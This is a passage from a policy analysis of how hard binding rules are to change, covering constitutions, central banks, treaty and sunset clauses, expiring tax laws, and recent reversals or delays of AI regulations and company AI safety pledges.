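His result also depends on which countries count as democracies. With a stricter definition that leaves 72 countries, the relationship for all amendments is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level in his full model, though it remains strong for important amendments. A comparison of countries also cannot show that the rules caused the difference. Distrust between parties may lead them both to insist on a strict amendment rule and to agree on few amendments later.

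Formal rules and political conditions can together affect how hard a constitution is to amend. Greece's constitution, for example, requires a general election between the two stages of an amendment, supposedly so that voters can have a say. According to *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, constitutional questions hardly feature in these elections, and distrust between the parties is the main obstacle to amendment. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* reports that, in democracies around the world, both the rules and levels of trust and civic engagement predicted how often countries amended their constitutions. Their effects depended on how salient the amendment was.

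The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A strict amendment rule probably does reduce the number of important amendments in democracies, but a lenient one doesn't ensure that politicians will update a constitution when it needs updating.

### Whether expected defeat leads to insulation

None of these studies tests why politicians make rules hard to change. Testing this requires comparing governments with similar aims but different chances of losing power.

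De Figueiredo argues that electorally weak groups are the ones that insulate their policies. His 2003 study of American states supports this with evidence on the item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items without rejecting the whole budget. A legislature that adopts the item veto gives up some of its own power over spending. Legislators who want low spending and expect to stay in control have little to gain from this, but the veto could restrain a later majority that wants to spend more. He found that fiscally conservative legislatures were more likely to adopt the item veto when they were at risk of losing power.

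States usually adopt the item veto only once, however, so the study has a few dozen adoptions at most. De Figueiredo also had to infer legislators' expectations from their electoral position. Some may have wanted the veto for a more immediate reason, such as already having a governor from their own party in office.

Swedish municipalities provide a larger number of comparable governments. They operate under the same national laws, levy their own income tax, and usually have a recognisable left-wing or right-wing majority. Per Pettersson-Lidbom used two decades of their accounts in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (2001). He estimated that a right-wing government would leave about 15 per cent more debt if it were certain of defeat than if it were certain of re-election, while a left-wing government would leave about 11 per cent less.

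The result for the left fits Persson and Svensson's model of strategic debt, in which a high-spending government facing defeat borrows less, rather than Alesina and Tabellini's, in which it borrows more. A recession could both increase borrowing and cost governments their majorities, but it could not easily explain why the left and the right changed their borrowing in opposite directions.

Pettersson-Lidbom could not observe what the politicians expected, so he estimated their chances of re-election from electoral data. Swedish municipalities may also be a poor guide to national politics, where parties disagree about more than the level of spending. Parties that mainly disagree about what to spend money on might behave more as Alesina and Tabellini suppose.

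Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested a similar idea about courts in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014). A party that may soon be in opposition has a reason to let judges strike down laws, because the judges could then protect it from the next government. In their data on 204 countries between 1781 and 2011, the share whose constitutions gave judges this power rose from 38 per cent in 1951 to 83 per cent in 2011. Countries were more likely to adopt constitutional review when the leading parties were close in strength. Federalism and the spread of ideas from other countries explained adoption less well.

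A governing party facing close competition may still expect to win. In de Figueiredo's model, only the weaker party wants insulation with moderate drawbacks, and two evenly matched parties might prefer an informal truce. Ginsburg and Versteeg's result fits his model better if constitutional review has few drawbacks for its creators, because both parties then have reason to want it. The result also fits Mueller's argument that some kinds of insulation make government work better. Some adoptions of review may have insulated very little, because a constitution can authorise judges to strike down laws without giving them enough independence to do it.

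### Independent central banks and inflation

Central banks are the most studied example of insulation, partly because inflation is an obvious measure of their success. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so the lower inflation seemed to have no economic downside.

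This fits the theory that an independent central banker makes a promise of low inflation believable. But the causation could run the other way, or a third factor could explain both. Germans had lived through hyperinflation in the 1920s, and voters there might have punished any government that let prices rise quickly, even without an independent central bank. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that banks and other financial firms lobby both for low inflation and for a central bank that will deliver it. Once he allowed for the strength of this lobby, independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries.

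New Zealand made its central bank independent by law in 1989. Under the same government, inflation had already fallen from about 16 per cent in 1987 to about 6 per cent in 1989. The law may have helped keep inflation low afterwards, but it cannot explain the earlier fall. A study that only compared the 1980s with the 1990s would overstate the law's effect.

The relationship is also weaker outside rich countries. In a 1992 study of up to 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often. Argentina had replaced its governor almost once a year on average. This suggests that a law protects a central bank only if governments obey it, but high inflation can also lead governments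 to dismiss governors, so reverse causation is a problem for turnover too.

Turkey shows how the two measures can diverge. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, while pressing for lower interest rates. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. Energy prices raised inflation across the world that year, but few other countries had inflation close to Turkey's.

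Better evidence for an effect comes from Britain in May 1997. Five days after an election, the new Labour government unexpectedly announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds, which reflects how much inflation investors expect, narrowed almost immediately. German-style attitudes to inflation cannot have developed in a few days, so the announcement must have changed what investors believed. But investors may have been reacting partly to what it revealed about the new government's aims, and the change in yields combines any such reaction with the effect of independence.

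## How expiry, review and exit clauses have worked

The 1998 law that made the Bank of England independent lets the Treasury take back control of interest rates in "extreme economic circumstances". An order to do so lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. A government that wants to keep control past 28 days therefore needs a majority in both houses, whereas the Bank's independence has no end date and continues unless a majority votes to end it.

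With an expiry date, or sunset clause, the people who want to keep a rule have to assemble a majority, rather than the people who want to end it. Three other clauses are also meant to keep a binding arrangement open to revision, but they shift this burden less or differently.

| Clause | Who has to find the votes | Result if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Those who want to keep the rule | The rule ends |
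| Scheduled review | Those who want to change it, although the question comes up without their help | The rule continues |
| Amendment | Those who want to change it | The rule continues |
| Withdrawal | Nobody, because one member can leave alone | The rule continues for the others |

Suppose a treaty has 100 members, and any decision takes 51 votes. Forty-five members want to keep the treaty, 40 want to end it, and 15 abstain. If the treaty has no end date, it survives, because its opponents have only 40 votes. If it expires unless members renew it, it ends, because its supporters have only 45.

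Expiry also means that veto players who could have blocked a law's repeal can instead block its renewal. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban ended in September 2004 without a vote to repeal it, although polls suggested that most Americans wanted to keep it.

A scheduled review is much weaker, but it can still help if Freitas-Groff is right that many policies last because nobody looks at them again.

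### Why governments sign short treaties

Governments usually limit how long their treaties last, even though binding themselves permanently might make their promises more believable. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most had a limited duration, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones.

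Her sample contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. According to the book's chapter on escape and withdrawal, 70 per cent let a member withdraw and 19 per cent let it suspend some obligations in difficult times. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, no suspension clause and no end date.

Koremenos argues that governments choose short terms when they cannot predict who will gain from an agreement. Suppose two governments each gain 6 from an agreement in its first five years. With probability *q*, a shock then shifts the gains so far towards one of them that the other breaks the agreement, which leaves each with only 3 in the next five years. If the agreement expires after five years, they can negotiate a new equal division, but the talks reduce each government's gain by 1.

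Permanent agreement: 6 + 6(1 − *q*) + 3*q* = 12 − 3*q*

Five-year agreement, then a new one: 6 + 6 − 1 = 11

The short agreement is better if *q* is above one third, or above two thirds if the talks cost 2. This matches the two main influences in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005). Uncertainty makes a limited duration more attractive, and the cost of using one makes it less so. The example assumes that the second negotiation succeeds. If it might fail, a permanent agreement becomes more attractive.

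The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Koremenos (2019) explains in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the limited term made agreement possible because everyone could accept the quotas for a few years. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

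She counts the end of the coffee quotas as a success, comparing it to a patient leaving hospital once a broken limb has healed. The United States had joined to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, and it no longer needed the quotas. But coffee prices fell sharply after the quotas ended in 1989, and many growers would not have considered the problem solved. Her warning against treating every treaty that ends as a failure is more convincing, since governments often replace one short agreement with another.

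Her statistics fit the argument fairly well. In a 2009 working paper on 145 of the agreements, her coders found serious uncertainty about future conditions in 80 per cent of the economic agreements and 48 per cent of the environmental ones. The economic agreements were also more likely to have an end date. The coders had to infer this uncertainty from background research, although different people recorded the treaties' clauses. Uncertainty is unlikely to be the only cause. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also affect the duration governments choose.

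### Leaving a treaty alone

A right to withdraw makes governments more willing to join a treaty, but it also makes the other members less able to rely on them. Laurence Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares this right to insurance. Members will quit whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient if leaving is too easy, but if it is too hard, some governments will refuse to join and others will break the rules when compliance becomes too burdensome. Most clauses compromise by requiring six or twelve months' notice, and few require a reason. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties gives a member a right to leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

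The Paris climate agreement of 2015 bars withdrawal for three years and then requires a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the clause delayed the withdrawal for more than three years, until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. His successor rejoined at once, and the country was outside the agreement for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had already run out, so the second withdrawal took only a year.

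### Twenty-five years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and bars the other members from having them. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed that it last indefinitely. According to Michal Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies objected because they could not foresee how nuclear technology or their own security would develop. Italy's delegate warned against imprisoning later generations in "an iron corset" that might burst.

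During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with any member free to leave when a term ended. The Soviet Union rejected this because it made leaving too easy. The final text instead required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of members would extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A separate clause lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea invoked that clause in 2003.

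By the 1995 conference, the European allies supported a permanent treaty. The doubters were now mostly developing countries, which complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. They feared that a permanent treaty would remove the pressure to do more, and some wanted a series of fixed terms instead.

Countries that opposed extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely did not have the votes to stop it. Rauf and Johnson (1995) count about 80 countries that supported indefinite extension in the opening debate, ten that opposed it and seven that preferred an alternative. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Canada then collected signatures of support from at least 90 of the 179 members. But the treaty would have been weaker if many members had voted against the extension, so the majority had a reason to bargain. The conference president,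 Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, got everyone to accept that a majority existed, which made a vote unnecessary.

In return, members promised the doubters stronger reviews every five years, a programme of steps towards disarmament, and support for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). Negotiators finished one of these steps, a treaty banning nuclear tests, on schedule in September 1996, but it has never entered into force.

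The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have had little power to enforce the rest of the treaty. A final document needs unanimous approval, and members last adopted one in 2010, according to *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (Jiji Press, 2026). Goodman (2026) writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each failed over a single regional issue. The treaty remained in force after each failure.

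The countries that wanted disarmament had therefore exchanged a deadline for a review that any member can block. That doesn't mean they should have held out for fixed terms. Most of them also relied on the treaty to keep their neighbours from building nuclear weapons, so a threat to let it lapse would have been hard to believe. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows the danger of a fixed term. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and expired in February 2026 with no successor.

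### The review conference that the United Nations never held

At the founding conference of the United Nations in 1945, many smaller countries disliked the veto that the Charter gave to five permanent members of the Security Council. One concession they received was a promise to consider a review of the Charter. If no review conference had met within ten years, the proposal to hold one would automatically go on the General Assembly's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Council's eleven members could then call the conference, and no permanent member could veto the decision.

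In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to suggest a date. The committee never suggested one, and the conference has still not met.

The UN Charter's drafters had made it easier to hold a review conference, but no easier to change the Charter. Two-thirds of all members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify any amendment. Governments that wanted to restrict the veto could have held a conference, but any one of those five could then have blocked the change.

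The ordinary amendment procedure has worked for smaller changes. In 1963 the UN General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15, because dozens of new African and Asian countries had joined. Of the permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the change by August 1965. Refusal would have offended a large part of the world, and the new seats did not affect their vetoes. No proposal to weaken the veto or add permanent members has succeeded.

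### How Intelsat changed its voting rules

Intelsat, an international consortium that ran communications satellites, began in 1964 under agreements that its members expressly called interim. Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, started with 61 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share above 50 per cent however many countries joined. It also managed the system. On major decisions Comsat needed support from partners with another 12.5 per cent, but no decision could pass without Comsat.

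The Europeans accepted this because they had little satellite technology of their own and did not want to be left out. They expected to be in a stronger position later, so they insisted that the arrangement be temporary. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, followed by a conference, which opened in Washington that February. The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

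The deadline ensured that talks began, but it doesn't explain why the United States gave up votes. The interim rules stayed in force until their replacement was ready, so the United States could legally have stalled indefinitely. But an international call needs a ground station at each end, and foreign telephone authorities controlled the other end. France and Germany were also developing their own satellite. The United States wanted a single global system, so it needed its partners to stay and route their traffic through it.

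Under the permanent agreements, a member's share of the investment depended on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board. Decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, regardless of their shares. Comsat could therefore no longer block a decision alone. The largest gains went to other heavy users, especially in Western Europe. Small countries gained an assembly in which each state had one vote, but it had much less power over money than the board. Comsat continued to manage the system during a six-year transition.

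Some writers propose Intelsat as a model for governing AI. Its renegotiation succeeded where the UN review failed, mainly because its dominant member, the United States, risked losing customers and facing a rival network if it refused to compromise. A permanent member of the Security Council, by contrast, loses little by refusing to reform the veto. A scheduled renegotiation gives weaker members an occasion to use their bargaining power, but it helps them only if they have some at the time.

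### Sunset reviews of American state agencies

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which state agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. Thirty-six states had such laws by the early 1980s. Common Cause, the citizens' group that had promoted the idea, counted about 1,500 reviews in the first years and reported that nearly one in five ended in closure.

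Many of the closed bodies were small boards or were already inactive. Colorado reportedly spent about $212,000 on its first 13 reviews and closed three agencies whose budgets totalled $6,810. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much of legislators' time.

Texas has kept its expiry system since 1977 and reviews most agencies about every twelve years. Roughly four reviews in five have ended with the agency continuing, and fewer than one in ten with outright abolition. In most other cases, the legislature moved the work to another agency. Some of the abolished agencies would have closed anyway, so the share that closed overstates how many closures the deadline caused. But that share also doesn't count the reforms that the legislature attached to renewals, such as new complaint procedures or seats on licensing boards for members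 of the public.

A deadline can also let a politician hold up a renewal to get something unrelated. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, needed a renewal that almost nobody opposed. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, held up the necessary bill to force a special session on other matters, including a bill on which toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and the legislature renewed the board but did not pass the toilet bill.

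Reviews without an expiry date avoid this problem but work only if someone acts on the findings. Frazier reports in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that nine American federal agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. Frazier also cites a later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies, which found that about 90 per cent led the agencies to revise, clarify or remove text. Frazier infers that most rules need reform, but agencies may have chosen to review rules they already wanted to change, and a clarification can be trivial.

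### Tax cuts written to expire

President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts were set to expire after 2010 because of a Senate rule. Republicans used reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. Under that procedure, if a senator objects to a provision that adds to deficits beyond the years the budget covers, keeping it takes 60 votes. Supporters avoided that threshold by giving the cuts an end date, and the bill passed with 58 votes.

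When the Bush tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2010, Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. They wanted to keep the cuts for most people and end them for the rich, but Senate Republicans blocked this. Letting everything expire would have raised most people's taxes during a weak recovery, so President Obama agreed to extend all the cuts for two years. In January 2013 Congress made them permanent except for the highest incomes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group, calculated that 82 per cent of the cuts survived by value.

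The expiry date mattered for the other 18 per cent. Republicans controlled the House in 2013 and would almost certainly have refused to raise the top rate if the lower one had been permanent. Because the old rates were due to return automatically, Obama could refuse to renew the cut in the top rate, which rose from 35 to 39.6 per cent.

In 2017 Republicans used the same procedure to cut taxes. They made the corporate tax cut permanent but let most of the individual cuts expire after 2025. In 2025 they again held the presidency and both houses, and the July law that cut the clean energy credits also made most of the individual tax cuts permanent. Under the usual accounting method, extending them would cost about $3.8 trillion over ten years. Senate Republicans instead used a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue anyway, which made the extension look almost free. This change in accounting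 let them avoid the budget rule that had led to both expiry dates.

In both cases, millions of voters would have faced a visible tax rise if legislators had not acted. The ban on semi-automatic weapons also had broad support, but few voters would lose money when it lapsed, and its opponents were well organised. Renewal depends partly on who would notice a policy's loss, so an expiry date is a poor test of whether the policy works.

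### Uncertainty and repeated lobbying

People cannot plan well around a law that may soon end. The 2001 American law abolished the federal tax on large inheritances for 2010 alone and would have restored it in 2011 at a top rate of 55 per cent, so a family's tax bill could depend on whether a relative died a few days earlier or later. The federal tax credit for wind power lapsed at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and new capacity fell by more than 70 per cent in each following year. Some of that fall came from developers hurrying to finish projects before the deadline.

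A law with a distant end date, or none, isn't necessarily more predictable, because legislators can cut it early, as they did with the clean energy credits. A known expiry date can be easier to plan for than an unexpected repeal. Legislators can also protect investments already made. Each qualifying wind farm, for example, received the wind credit for ten years even if Congress let the credit lapse for new ones. Late renewal does more damage than the expiry date itself, because a company deciding in November whether to build gains little from a renewal that Congress passes the following January.

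Lobbying over renewals is harder to prevent by design. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent only in 2015. The law professor Rebecca Kysar argued in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary tax breaks let legislators seek campaign contributions from the same beneficiaries at every renewal.

A company should be willing to spend more to obtain a permanent tax break than a two-year one, so repeated renewals need not increase the total it spends. Each renewal also gives opponents another chance to object. But the beneficiaries know exactly how much the tax break is worth, while each taxpayer who pays for it loses too little to notice. Congress also tended to renew dozens of temporary tax breaks in one bill, often at the end of the year, so legislators seldom had to vote on whether any one of them should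 continue.

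## Which AI rules and pledges have been reversed since 2023

AI rules are too new for anyone to measure their lifespans as Lewis did for federal agencies, but governments and companies have already changed several of them. These changes required anything from one president's signature to the agreement of most EU member states. The last column of the table shows the time from adoption to the change, or to early December 2026 if nothing has changed.

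| Rule or pledge | Formal barrier to change | What happened | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (October 2023) | The president's signature | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 15 months |
| US limits on AI chip exports to most countries (January 2025) | A decision by the Commerce Department | The department dropped them in May 2025 | 4 months |
| EU AI Act (August 2024) | A Commission proposal, then votes in Parliament and among member states | A law of July 2026 delayed its high-risk duties and added two bans | 2 years |
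| Colorado AI Act (May 2024) | Simple majorities and the governor's signature | Legislators delayed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 | 15 months, then 2 years |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | Simple majorities and the governor's signature | It takes effect in January 2027 | 12 months |
| US order against state AI laws (December 2025) | The president's signature | It remains in force | 12 months |
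| Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons (June 2018) | The company's own decision | Google removed it in February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research (July 2023) | The company's own decision | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 | 10 months |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards (September 2023) | Approval by the company's board | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
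| White House accord (September 2026) | None | It remains in place | 2 months |

### Rules that a president can withdraw alone

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks. It also used a Cold War law on industrial production to make companies tell the government when they trained the most powerful models and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so without Congress, so he faced none of the obstacles that a new majority faces when it tries to repeal a statute.

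Revoking Biden's order did not undo all its effects. Agencies had already finished most of their tasks, and the government institute that tests new models continued under another name. Some of the policy also came back. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered a scheme for the government to scrutinise the most advanced models before release. The scheme is voluntary, whereas Biden's reporting rules were compulsory.

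Export rules for AI chips have been both loosened and tightened. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration limited how many advanced chips companies could sell to most countries. The Commerce Department dropped this rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

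Some members of Congress now want a statute that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The next Congress could still repeal the ban, but a president could no longer lift it alone. This resembles the insulation Moe described, except that these legislators want to protect the ban from the present administration as well as later ones.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to apply later. It has no special protection against amendment, which follows the same procedure as the original Act. The European Commission must propose a change, and Parliament and at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must approve it.

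*The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis from about mid-2025 by the European think tank CFG, predicted that the Act "will be difficult to amend." The Commission proposed an amendment, known as the AI omnibus, on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the member states did so on 29 June, according to the European Union's final text. It entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after it was proposed, compared with almost 1,200 days for the original Act.

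The omnibus mainly postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. Under the original Act, systems that help decide matters such as hiring, credit and policing had to comply from 2 August 2026. They now have until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time.

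On a plain reading, CFG's prediction was wrong, but the omnibus was an easy test of it. Without the omnibus, the high-risk duties would have begun six days later, before companies had the standards they needed to comply. The Commission, Parliament and enough member states all preferred a later date. In Tsebelis's model, this means the existing policy lay outside the range that veto players protect. The omnibus is therefore little guide to what would happen if one veto player liked the existing text and the others wanted to change it.

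CFG also argued that the Act left out defence, labour market disruption and concentration of power, and might commit Europe to an approach that did not suit the way AI developed. The omnibus did not extend the Act to any of these subjects.

Legislators kept some rules and tightened others. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, kept their original timetable. From 2 December 2026 the Act also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gained the power to inspect companies and to charge those that refuse to comply up to 5 per cent of their average daily turnover for each day of delay. But the omnibus weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously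 had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they must support that understanding.

The postponement will have effects after 2027, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. If a company starts selling a program in November 2027 that ranks job applicants, it can keep selling it to private employers after the duties begin on 2 December without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Under the original date, the program would have had to comply from the start. Many AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long, but it rewards companies for leaving old systems unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

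### What the Commission can change by itself

The Commission can amend some parts of the AI Act without a new law. It can add or remove high-risk uses within the areas the Act already covers, and it can change the computing power threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It cannot add a ban or move the dates on which the main duties begin, so those changes needed the omnibus.

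Parliament or the member states can block such an amendment, normally within three months, but those who object must find the votes. Suppose the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, and 300 of the 720 members of Parliament support the change, 340 oppose it and 80 abstain. An ordinary bill would fail with those votes, but the Commission's amendment takes effect unless the member states object, because Parliament needs an absolute majority of 361 to block it.

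The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024. The period renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object at least three months before it ends, and they can revoke the power at any time. This makes the technical parts of the Act easier to update than a normal law, but elected bodies can still take back control. The omnibus gave the Commission a similar five-year power to relax duties that overlap with other product laws, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

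The Act also requires regular reviews. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, officials must assess every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and bans. A broader review is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. In its first yearly report, the Commission left the question of new high-risk areas to the 2028 review, as the Act allows.

The omnibus has made that review less useful. The review is due on the day the duties for AI in products begin, so it can't draw on any experience of them, and the duties for other high-risk systems will be only eight months old. The review date in the original law made sense with the original timetable, but legislators postponed the duties without moving the review.

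### Colorado, Illinois and New York

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that high-risk systems did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly asked the legislature to revisit it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Legislators repeatedly failed to agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. That autumn the governor set up a working group, and legislators later adopted its proposals with few changes.

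On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will help make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and in some cases offer human review. The replacement is stricter in some respects. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes that it removes an exemption for small businesses and a legal defence for companies that follow recognised standards.

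CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, as saying the first "was pretty aggressive". Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department sued to block that law, and legislators replaced it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have hurried them, but Governor Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the original.

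Colorado and the European Union took almost the same time to change their AI laws, despite facing very different barriers. Colorado replaced its law three days before the second anniversary of its signing, and the EU's omnibus took effect five days before the second anniversary of the AI Act taking effect. In each case legislators finished within seven weeks of the date the main duties would have begun. The approaching deadline seems to explain the timing better than the number of votes required. A long delay before a law applies gives its opponents time to organise, while the people it is meant to protect have not yet received anything they would miss, unlike the recipients of the American clean energy credits that Congress cut.

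Other states have added rules. Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, only after legislators had agreed to soften it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, a commercial database. Nobody has repealed either law, but Colorado's experience suggests that a law is at risk in the months before it takes effect, as New York's is now.

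### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law can stop all fifty states from regulating AI, and a state legislature cannot repeal it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill that also cut the clean energy credits. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

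The administration then tried to get much the same result without Congress. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these measures and notes that none is a statute. The next president could withdraw the order as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

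In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Biden order supports his view that much can change in that time, since all the events in the table's government rows happened within just over three years.

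The proposal became the FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original text would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a different approach, in which federal law would override only weaker state laws. States could then respond to a new risk with stricter rules, but they could not go below the federal minimum. Rules that are too weak would therefore be much easier to correct than rules that are too strict. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law that requires more audits but fewer reports is stricter or weaker than the federal one.

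Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they cannot pass the new version alone. Lau and colleagues give them 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and at least 259 in the House. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto. But the states also have support beyond congressional Democrats. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November governors from both parties asked Congress to leave them room to protect consumers, workers and children.

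### Company pledges

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with a trust set up to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) says that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

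Anthropic may have added the new condition because it concluded that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful companies carried on. But a close race is also when a pause would hurt the company most, and so when outsiders have most reason to want a binding promise. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example faced the same temptation to abandon its promise. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed its promise because it learned something about the world or only because keeping it would now hurt the company.

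In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. It dissolved the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had published no figures that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping the pledge. Google's reversal was easier to see because the company deleted its pledge on weapons from a public web page, and reporters noticed almost immediately.

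The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes more oversight procedures than these pledges did. Six companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is one page long and, according to Crowell & Moring, suggests only that it might make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

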